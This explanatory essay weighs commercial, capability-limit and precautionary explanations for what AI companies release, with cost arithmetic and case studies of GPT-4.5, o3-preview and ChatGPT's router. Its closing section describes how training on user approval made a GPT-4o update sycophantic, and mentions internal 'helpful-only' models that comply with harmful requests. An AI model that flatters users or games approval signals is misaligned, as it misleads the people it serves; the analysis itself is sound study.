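# Do commercial incentives explain what AI companies release, and what would their undisclosed experiments show?

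## The claim, its rivals and what each predicts

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them, mainly as chat assistants and as services that other firms build into their own software. These products are similar in that they are moderate in size and cost, have an agreeable manner, and keep the same weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) after release. The companies also run models that nobody outside can use. Some of these become products a few months later, others are experiments, and a few have produced published results without being released. Anyone who judges the state of AI from the products has to make some assumption about how much the unreleased models differ from them, and why.

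One view, the commercial explanation, is that a company gives a product its form because that form earns the most money or protects a lead over rivals, even though the company could build something different. Strong sales of agreeable, mid-priced assistants do not establish this, because every company sells things that bring in money. For the explanation to hold, the company must also have passed over another system that it had or could have had.

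According to the commercial explanation, companies build what customers pay for, so they work on fast, pleasant, affordable assistants and leave other designs alone. They also hide what would help a competitor. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) asked why a company would give its rivals the same tools that speed up its own research. The same reasoning applies to findings as well as models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay on why companies leave safety work unpublished, lists among the reasons that some of it would also make a competitor's models stronger.

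The two claims can conflict, because a company that hides its best model gives up what customers would have paid for it. Customers can easily switch AI suppliers, as the forum essay *unit economics vs the singularity* points out, so a company that cannot offer the cheapest model has to keep offering the best one. In July 2026, *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from the technology newsletter Big Technology, examined when hiding a model might still be profitable. It argued that one or two companies with a long lead do best by selling the model itself at a high markup, while if several companies are equally advanced, profits come from products built on top of the models. If the lead is narrow, as the newsletter judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's to be, a company might keep its best model and use it to build software that its own customers cannot match. The newsletter conceded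 that this would probably wipe out the income from selling model access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disavowed the idea that same week.

According to the capability-limit explanation, companies release the products they do because they cannot yet build anything much better. This can be true even if an internal model looks far ahead in a demonstration, because the model may be too unreliable to sell. A 2024 essay republished by The Digital Insider distinguishes capability from reliability. A system that gets a task right nine times in ten is capable of the task, but the methods that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%, and buyers expect software to work every time.

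The precaution explanation is that a company or a government withholds or restricts a system because it judges the system unsafe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some want future models kept for internal use only.

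All three explanations can hold for one product. Caution can also serve a company's commercial interests. When Anthropic declared its Claude Mythos model too risky for public release in April 2026, Fortune (2026) remarked that the stance could pay off in the long run for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares. Cost can make the commercial explanation hard to separate from a limit on capability. Suppose a company has a model that beats its own product but needs fifty times the computation to answer a question. The commercial explanation seems to fit, because the company could sell the model but customers would refuse the price. Yet the price is high because engineers do not know how to make the model cheaper, which is a limit on capability. Which explanation applies depends largely on whether "could build" means at any price or at a price somebody would pay.

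### How a model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert survey, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating a system already in use. After gathering and cleaning the data, developers run pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Capability limits first affect what companies can release at this stage, since no company can sell a design it does not know how to train. Money also affects it, because few companies can afford many pre-training runs and so they have to choose which kind of model to train.

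Post-training, which follows this first large pass, gives the model its manner and many of its skills. Developers show it good answers to imitate, and they reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, that a computer can confirm as correct. Because developers choose what to reward, the model can reflect their wish to please paying users. It can also reflect their caution, since they train it to refuse dangerous requests. Companies also make versions that they do not release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes "helpful-only" models, which companies use in research and which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

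Companies also choose a model's size, price and reasoning effort, which is the amount of computation it spends on a request before answering. They pay for inference, the running of a trained model, each time it answers a request. A company can reduce this cost by distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the outputs of a larger one. It may then sell the small model and keep the large one for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 gains in ability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A company may therefore get much better results than its customers do from the same model by letting it work for longer, so better results inside the company would not necessarily mean it has a secret model. The claim that companies build what customers pay for applies most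 directly to these choices, although the cost of computation also reflects technical constraints.

Next the developer builds the model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and content filters. The developer can take precautions at this stage through the filters, which can block a request or an answer even when the model would have complied.

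Companies usually deploy a model internally before releasing it. Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An internal-only model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. The release gap is the difference, in time or measured ability, between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Any of the three explanations can account for such a gap, since staff may still be fixing the model, testing it for dangers, or using it to get further ahead while competitors do without.

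Developers update their products after release, but the products lack continual learning, which is the lasting improvement of a model from its own experience after release. This omission has more than one possible cause. A model that keeps learning may forget old skills, which is a technical obstacle. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that the model may also forget its safety training, because that training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

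### Degrees of secrecy

Developers commonly publish a system card with a released model, a document that describes its abilities, tests and risks. Outsiders know far less about models that companies use internally, though how much less varies from case to case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this lack of information among the main gaps in the evidence.

Outsiders learn of some experiments only by accident. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI. The number roughly indicates how much work goes unannounced, but we can't tell from it how many of the 52 were better than what xAI was selling.

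Outsiders know that other projects exist but lack details about them. In 2025 Google was encouraging its engineers to use "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant that it had trained on its proprietary data. Outsiders knew the assistant's name and purpose but could not measure how well it worked.

A company may also show a result without releasing the model. In 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills says the proof was found with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Anyone with the skill can check the proof without access to the model. But the proof doesn't show how much the work cost, how many attempts failed or how well the model does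 on tasks that are harder to check.

Lastly, an auditor may see evidence that the public gets only in summary or redacted form. The technology for this is improving. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which an outside institute, AVERI, examined Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that hid the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from Google. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and it graded them. The model was small and already publicly available, so the trial demonstrated the method without revealing anything secret.

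These degrees matter for the argument from silence, which infers that a company lacks an ability because it has not sold or announced it. If outsiders would not have heard of an experiment anyway, they can conclude very little from hearing nothing. Employees could disclose such experiments, but contracts often forbid it. The political sociologist Isabelle Ferreras quotes an open letter in which current and former AI workers complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves.

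### Who thinks profit governs the companies

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk, argues that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. According to the essay, a company has to train the strongest models itself to study them and to attract the people who can build them, and only large technology firms and big investors can pay for the computing. Those backers would be imprudent to spend billions on a model that the company might decline to release for altruistic reasons. So even the most safety-minded founders must act as though they were maximising profit, or the money and chips will go to somebody else. The essay grants that safety and profit often coincide, since customers want reliable products, but concludes that charters and voluntary safety policies last only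 until they become expensive.

The essay's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman and then took him back. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that, in between, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Later events gave the essay's side more evidence. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment with published goals on which the company grades itself, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, also expresses doubt that the governance of OpenAI and Anthropic is well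 equipped to ensure safety.

The companies' published research provides weaker evidence. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that business incentives increasingly shape what corporate laboratories study, and that only 4% of corporate papers covered high-stakes subjects such as persuasion and misinformation. But the figure was also low for academic papers, at 6%, even though universities don't sell chatbots.

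There are several answers to the essay. In markets with a few large firms, companies have room to make decisions that cost them money. Companies in other industries keep expensive voluntary promises, sometimes to protect their reputation and sometimes because the people in charge believe in them. On this view the founders' aims matter, and at Anthropic a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares, obliges the company to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board.

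Anthropic had raised $141 billion by then, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors therefore gave enormous sums to a company legally allowed to put something ahead of their returns, which is a problem for the essay's argument unless they expected the company never to do so. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing was written to sell shares, so it is poor evidence of what the founders would do under pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when the public benefit costs money.

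Fried and Reiter dispute the assumption that guardians of a company's mission always give way. They agree that such people may do too little, but say they may also do too much. OpenAI's board nearly wiped out the investors in 2023, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competitors. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, its non-profit foundation can still block company actions that bear on safety and security. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company may hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned delays in training a recent model to allow for more security. Employees in Mills's article feared that executives would choose profit.

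Others doubt that customers' wishes explain much. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in July 2024 that OpenAI had taken six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight for Android, which is slow for a company chasing demand, though he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were by then starting to change. The forum post *AI hasn’t seen widespread adoption* proposes that the companies concentrate on programming because they want to automate their own research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing centres on the same plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. If so, the company's own needs partly explain the coding tools it sells, though the motive is still partly commercial.

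### What each explanation predicts

Put loosely enough, each of the three explanations fits any product. They differ once one asks about particulars.

| | Commercial | Capability-limit | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Follows what customers will pay and what rivals charge; the company drops a good model that earns too little | Follows the cost of running the model, and falls as engineers learn to run it more cheaply | Does not settle access; the company turns away buyers who would pay |
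| **Release gap** | Widens when a lead is worth guarding; closes when a rival sells something equal | Short, mostly the time needed for finishing and testing | Longest for models with dangerous skills, such as hacking; closes when safeguards pass their tests |
| **Differences between companies** | Follow business models and customers | Small in kind; companies run into the same obstacles at about the same time | Follow safety policies and government demands; less cautious companies release similar abilities sooner |
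| **What an insider would find** | Working alternatives, shelved over margins, user numbers or rivals | Failed or half-working attempts, and staff trying to make them ready for sale | Worrying test results, and decisions to hold back that cost revenue |

The entries on the release gap overlap because a company might hold a model back for a year either to protect its lead or to prevent misuse, and the length of the delay doesn't show which. The event that ends the delay is more informative. If a rival starts selling an equal model, a company that was protecting its lead has lost its reason to wait and should release its own model quickly. A company that feared misuse still has some reason to wait, though less than before, since the ability is now available elsewhere.

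Companies with unusual finances are also worth watching. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Stix and colleagues cite, announced in 2024 that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. Until it has something to sell, customer demand cannot explain the models it builds.

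## The cost of serving a model: GPT-4.5 and o3

A popular model can cost more to run than to train. Running costs therefore influence which models a company sells, even if the company has no secrets to protect or safety concerns.

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers estimate that training a model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and that each token the model later reads or writes for a customer takes about 2N. The 2 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter, which adds about four more operations per parameter per token. A larger model therefore costs more to train and more to run on every request, while training on more text adds only a one-time cost.

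### Why heavy use favours smaller models

A smaller model trained on more text can often match the quality of a larger one. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training text for a fixed training budget. They concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training text. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Their calculation did not include the cost of serving the model.

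*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) includes the computation used to serve the model. For a given model quality, it finds the N and D that minimise 6ND + 2NT, where T is the number of tokens the model will read and write for customers over its lifetime. If T is small compared with D, the Chinchilla balance is still close to optimal. As T grows, the total is lowest with a smaller model trained for longer. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can cut total computation by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters with 2.84 times the text, which cuts total computation by 28%.

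The method requires a demand forecast because the developer must choose the model's size before training starts. It also assumes that two models of equal quality would receive the same number of requests. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller one may attract more because it can answer faster.

### A worked example

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results makes it possible to check the trade-off by hand. It predicts a model's loss L, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token, so lower is better:

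L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the constants to 240 data points read off a figure in the original paper. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

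For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 1.9739. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.1037. To reach the same loss, the smaller model needs a data term of 0.0530 (1.9739 − 1.8172 − 0.1037). Solving B/D^b = 0.0530 for D gives about 3.65 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the larger model used.

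The larger model takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion operations to train, which is 5.88 × 10²³. The smaller one takes 7.66 × 10²³, about 30% more, but it uses 2 × 35 billion fewer operations for every token the developer serves. Dividing the extra 1.78 × 10²³ training operations by that saving gives 2.54 trillion tokens, after which the smaller model has used less compute overall. At ten billion tokens a day, the developer would reach that point in a little over eight months.

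Applying the same steps to a 20-billion-parameter model shows that the gains from shrinking run out:

| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Operations to train | Operations to train and serve 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

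At 10 trillion served tokens, the 35-billion model saves about a quarter of the total compute, while the 20-billion model uses more compute than the model it replaces. The 20-billion model would break even only after serving about 13.6 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters could never reach this loss, because its size term alone would be too large.

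These figures are rough because the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, and the example is sensitive to the constants. With the original paper's unrounded constants, the 35-billion model needs only 2.57 trillion tokens and takes 8% less computation to train than the 70-billion one, so there is no extra training computation to offset. Those constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, which would make Chinchilla too large for its training text. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed it. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. With either set of constants, the smaller model is better once demand is high.

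The formula is also less reliable for very long training runs. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicted. The 35-billion model in the example uses about 104 tokens per parameter, near the edge of the ordinary range. The 20-billion model uses about 810, so the table probably overstates its quality. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer formula that predicts results outside the fitted range more accurately in most of the paper's comparisons.

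Counting operations also understates the advantage of small models, because an operation costs more when a company serves a model than when it trains one. During training, chips typically reach 40–60% of their theoretical speed. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and Sardana and colleagues report that chips may then reach only about 1%. If an operation costs 50 times as much during writing, the break-even point in the example falls from 2.54 trillion tokens to about 50 billion written tokens. Companies can recover some of the difference by storing the weights at lower precision and using cheaper chips. Sardana and colleagues compared a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters to the best alternatives at 2 trillion served tokens. The Chinchilla-style model needed only 1.3% more operations than the alternative with the fewest, but cost 36% more than the cheapest one.

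Developers do train this way. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. So many products could be moderate in size without their developers having a secret larger model or judging that customers would accept something worse. The calculation compares models of equal quality, so the developer rejects only a more expensive way to get the same result. A case in which a company had a better model and declined to sell it because of its cost would be stronger evidence for the commercial explanation.

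### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, on 27 February 2025 as a research preview for developers and subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, cost $2.50 and $10, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output.

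OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), describes the model as "not a replacement for GPT‑4o" and warns developers that the company might not serve it for long, because it had to balance current services against building future models. The improvement for customers was moderate. Testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71.4% and GPT-4o scored 53.6%. But o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons before it answers, scored 79.7% on GPQA and 87.3% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%.

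In April OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced that GPT-4.5 would be removed from the API on 14 July, less than five months after its release. OpenAI had told developers in *GPT-4.5 is live in the API!* that a typical query cost $68 per million tokens. That is about 37 times OpenAI's comparable figure for GPT-4.1, $1.84.

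GPT-4.1, the cheaper model, solved 54.6% of the problems in a software engineering test, against 38.0% for GPT-4.5, and it also did better at competition mathematics. GPT-4.5 stayed a few points ahead on science questions and on several tests of following instructions. OpenAI also said that users valued GPT-4.5's creativity, humour and writing, which it hoped to carry over into later models. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was withdrawing GPT-4.5 "to prioritize building future models" (*OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model*).

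Paying users kept access to GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT for almost another year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) scheduled its retirement from ChatGPT for 27 June 2026 and listed it among older models with limited usage.

This is fairly good evidence for the commercial explanation. OpenAI stopped selling developers a working model that some customers preferred for some purposes, when a much cheaper one did nearly as well. It also needed the same chips for its next models, so the decision didn't depend only on whether GPT-4.5 covered its running costs. OpenAI's statements did not give danger as the reason, unlike Anthropic's when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview a year later.

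But OpenAI was also limited in what it could build. It had made a much more expensive model for only a moderate improvement, while smaller reasoning models did better in mathematics and science. When GPT-4.5 was released, users found that it had better knowledge and a more natural manner but was still behind on many hard problems. An outsider who had only heard about the model before its release could easily have imagined that OpenAI had a large hidden lead.

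OpenAI probably did not withdraw GPT-4.5 because of its high price alone. In December 2025 it began selling GPT-5.2 Pro to developers at $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. The output price was higher than GPT-4.5's had been, and 12 times that of the ordinary GPT-5.2. In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a $500-a-month plan that included a faster version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI will evidently sell expensive products if it expects enough people to find the results worth the money. Outsiders also can't infer much about its costs or a model's size from its prices, since OpenAI publishes neither and can raise a price to discourage use when chips are scarce.

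### Large models as teachers

A model that costs too much to sell may still be worth having for distillation, which means training a smaller model on its output. Serving 10 trillion tokens with a 700-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating 100 billion tokens of training material for a smaller model would take only 1.4 × 10²³, about a quarter of what it took to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above. If the smaller model learns enough from this material, the company can sell most of the large model's quality at a fraction of the running cost. Not selling the large model also keeps competitors from buying its answers and training their own models on them.

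The best-known claim that a company kept a finished model in-house concerns Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 family. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it would release the model later that year, but it never did. In December 2024 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, reported that Anthropic had finished training the model and that it worked well. According to the report, Anthropic used it internally to produce training data and grade answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model it was already selling.

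Anthropic has not confirmed this account. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek that Anthropic had not used any larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contrary to rumours. This contradicts the account's central claim for at least one version of Sonnet, but Anthropic had released an improved version under the same name in October 2024, and Amodei did not specify which he meant. He also did not say whether Anthropic had completed Claude 3.5 Opus or why it never released the model to customers. Opus might have been too expensive for the improvement it offered, like GPT-4.5, or it might not have worked well enough. The case is therefore not an established example of a company hiding a better model.

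Many researchers expect companies to behave this way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. One doctoral student predicted that companies would train a large base model, distil it into the cheaper models they serve, and withhold the original because selling it would be uneconomical and would let others copy it. Researchers brought up the shortage of computing power in ten of the interviews. A former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling that computing to the public a poor use of it.

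In ten interviews, participants also argued the opposite, that companies need revenue and investors too badly to hold models back. A start-up founder pointed out that the leading laboratories have to raise about another $20 billion every year and show that sales are growing. The researchers were forecasting, not necessarily describing anything they had seen. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited through the literature on self-improving AI, so the group may take such scenarios more seriously than most researchers do.

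Smaller models can also produce training data for larger ones. OpenAI said it had developed techniques for training GPT-4.5 with data derived from smaller models. So an outsider who knows that a company used one model to train another can't conclude from this that the company had a better model in reserve.

### o3-preview and the o3 that OpenAI sold

Most of the expense of GPT-4.5 came from the model's size. A company can also spend more on a single answer by letting a model reason for longer, and in December 2024 OpenAI showed what this could achieve on ARC-AGI, a test made up of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find many of these puzzles easy, but AI models had long done badly on them.

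OpenAI let ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI test, try an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the model scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper setting had cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the expensive setting because it had not yet priced the model. ARC Prize later estimated that cost at roughly $4,500 per puzzle.

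The o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 was different from the earlier version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the new version scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it often ran out of time or returned nothing. It answered only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against relying on this figure because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the test, the new version scored below 3% and cost $1.22 to $2.52 per puzzle.

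OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it sold differed from the preview in several ways. The released o3 was a different model that could handle images as well as text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers could not buy as much computation per answer as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released model directly on that dataset, though the model's training data may have included some of the published puzzles.

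ARC Prize did not estimate how much each difference contributed, but its scores suggest that computation explains only part of the gap. The preview gained about 12 points when it used 172 times the computation, or roughly 5 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, a 23-point drop from the preview's cheaper setting to the sold o3 at medium effort would require cutting computation by a factor of about 20,000. The fall in cost from about $17 a puzzle to a few dollars suggests a far smaller cut. Scores usually rise more slowly near the top of a test, so a cut probably lowered the score more than this estimate implies. Even so, some of the gap is probably due to the preview's training on similar puzzles, or to OpenAI's decision to tune the sold version for other work.

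The preview is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden general ability than its score makes it seem. But it did show that OpenAI could reach a result four months before it sold anything called o3, using amounts of computation that almost no customer would have paid for.

By December 2025, a year after the demonstration, a commercially available model had beaten both of the o3 preview's scores. ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on the original test for $11.64 per puzzle, nearly 400 times less than its estimate for the preview's expensive setting. This drop in cost fits the capability-limit explanation. Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it in February 2026, less than a year after the released o3 had failed almost every puzzle.

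Companies had sold slow and expensive answers before. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o1-pro cost about $11 per puzzle, while o4-mini got 21% of the puzzles right at about five cents per puzzle. Customers who knew the difference and were willing to pay could choose between these models. For free ChatGPT users, OpenAI had to decide how much computation each question should get.

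### The automatic choice between fast and slow models

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, automated this decision. In ChatGPT, a program called a router assessed each question and sent it to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons first. Fortune (2025) quoted William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, as saying that the idea of combining models had been around since about 2018 and that outsiders could not know whether GPT-4 had already used a router.

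OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a system that chose a suitable one for people. Some users wanted the choice back, and OpenAI soon let them select "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" mode and restored access to GPT-4o, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

The router got more people to use the stronger models. By Altman's figures, the use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Most free users had evidently not been choosing a reasoning model, even when one might have given them a better answer.

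On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the new series, unless they selected reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarised a WIRED report in which a person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return for them once the technology improved. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had made the change to maximise choice.

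Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a company withdrawing a better service for commercial reasons. OpenAI had been sending hard questions to the stronger model for four months and could have continued without inventing anything. However, the claim about daily use comes from one anonymous source, and outsiders have not seen the numbers behind it.

Cost may have mattered as much as users' impatience. Reasoning models are more expensive to run, and OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who also have to wait for slow answers but pay more. Those subscribers may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. Both motives are commercial. If cost was the main problem, free users should get more reasoning as inference becomes cheaper, but if they mostly dislike waiting, cheaper inference will help only if it also makes answers faster.

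Later changes suggest that waiting mattered even to people who had chosen a reasoning model. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut in February after further testing, and described both changes as part of continuing experiments to balance quality against speed. Changing the settings of a finished model is a milder way of following users' preferences than training on their approval, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. Later in February OpenAI began testing advertisements for free and Go users, which gave it another reason to care how often they returned.

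OpenAI has since worked on the delay. The version of GPT-6 it introduced in ChatGPT in October 2026 can start answering while it is still reasoning or using tools, and add to the answer as it finds more. Users therefore no longer have to choose as strictly between a quick reply and a considered one. How good a model they get still depends on what they pay. In ordinary chats, free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna and most paying subscribers get GPT-6 Sol, while the most thorough reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra.

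## User approval as a training signal: GPT-4o in April 2025

Users' reactions influence a chatbot's manner as well as its speed and price. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. A company may have a commercial reason to tolerate it, since people might return more often to a chatbot that makes them feel good. It can also arise by accident, because developers train models on people's approval and people tend to approve of agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained in unusual detail how it trains its models and chooses between them.

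### How approval changes a model

In post-training, once a model has learned to imitate good answers, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

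Users can show that they like an answer by clicking a thumbs-up button. They cannot rate all the answers a model writes during training, so developers generally train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. A user who asks about a business plan can tell at once whether the answer is encouraging, but may need a year to find out whether it was right. Users can therefore give undeserved praise a thumbs-up, and the reward model will then score praise highly.

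Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's main training signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. If user ratings have a share w of the total weight, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.2w, so training favours flattery only when w is above 0.4. If w starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.25 would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

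Approval also affects which finished version a company releases. In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and usage patterns, which can include how often people come back. Even if a company never trained on these measures, its models would become more flattering over time if it kept releasing the version that scored best and flattering versions tended to score higher.

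Chai Research, which runs an AI character chat app, deliberately optimised for engagement in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company used conversation records to train a reward model that scored replies by how engaging they were likely to be. The chatbot then generated several replies at each turn and discarded the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J, had only 6 billion parameters, so these gains didn't require a more capable model. The experiment shows how much a company can gain by selecting for engagement, although longer conversations aren't necessarily more flattering.

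### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in ChatGPT in May 2024. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

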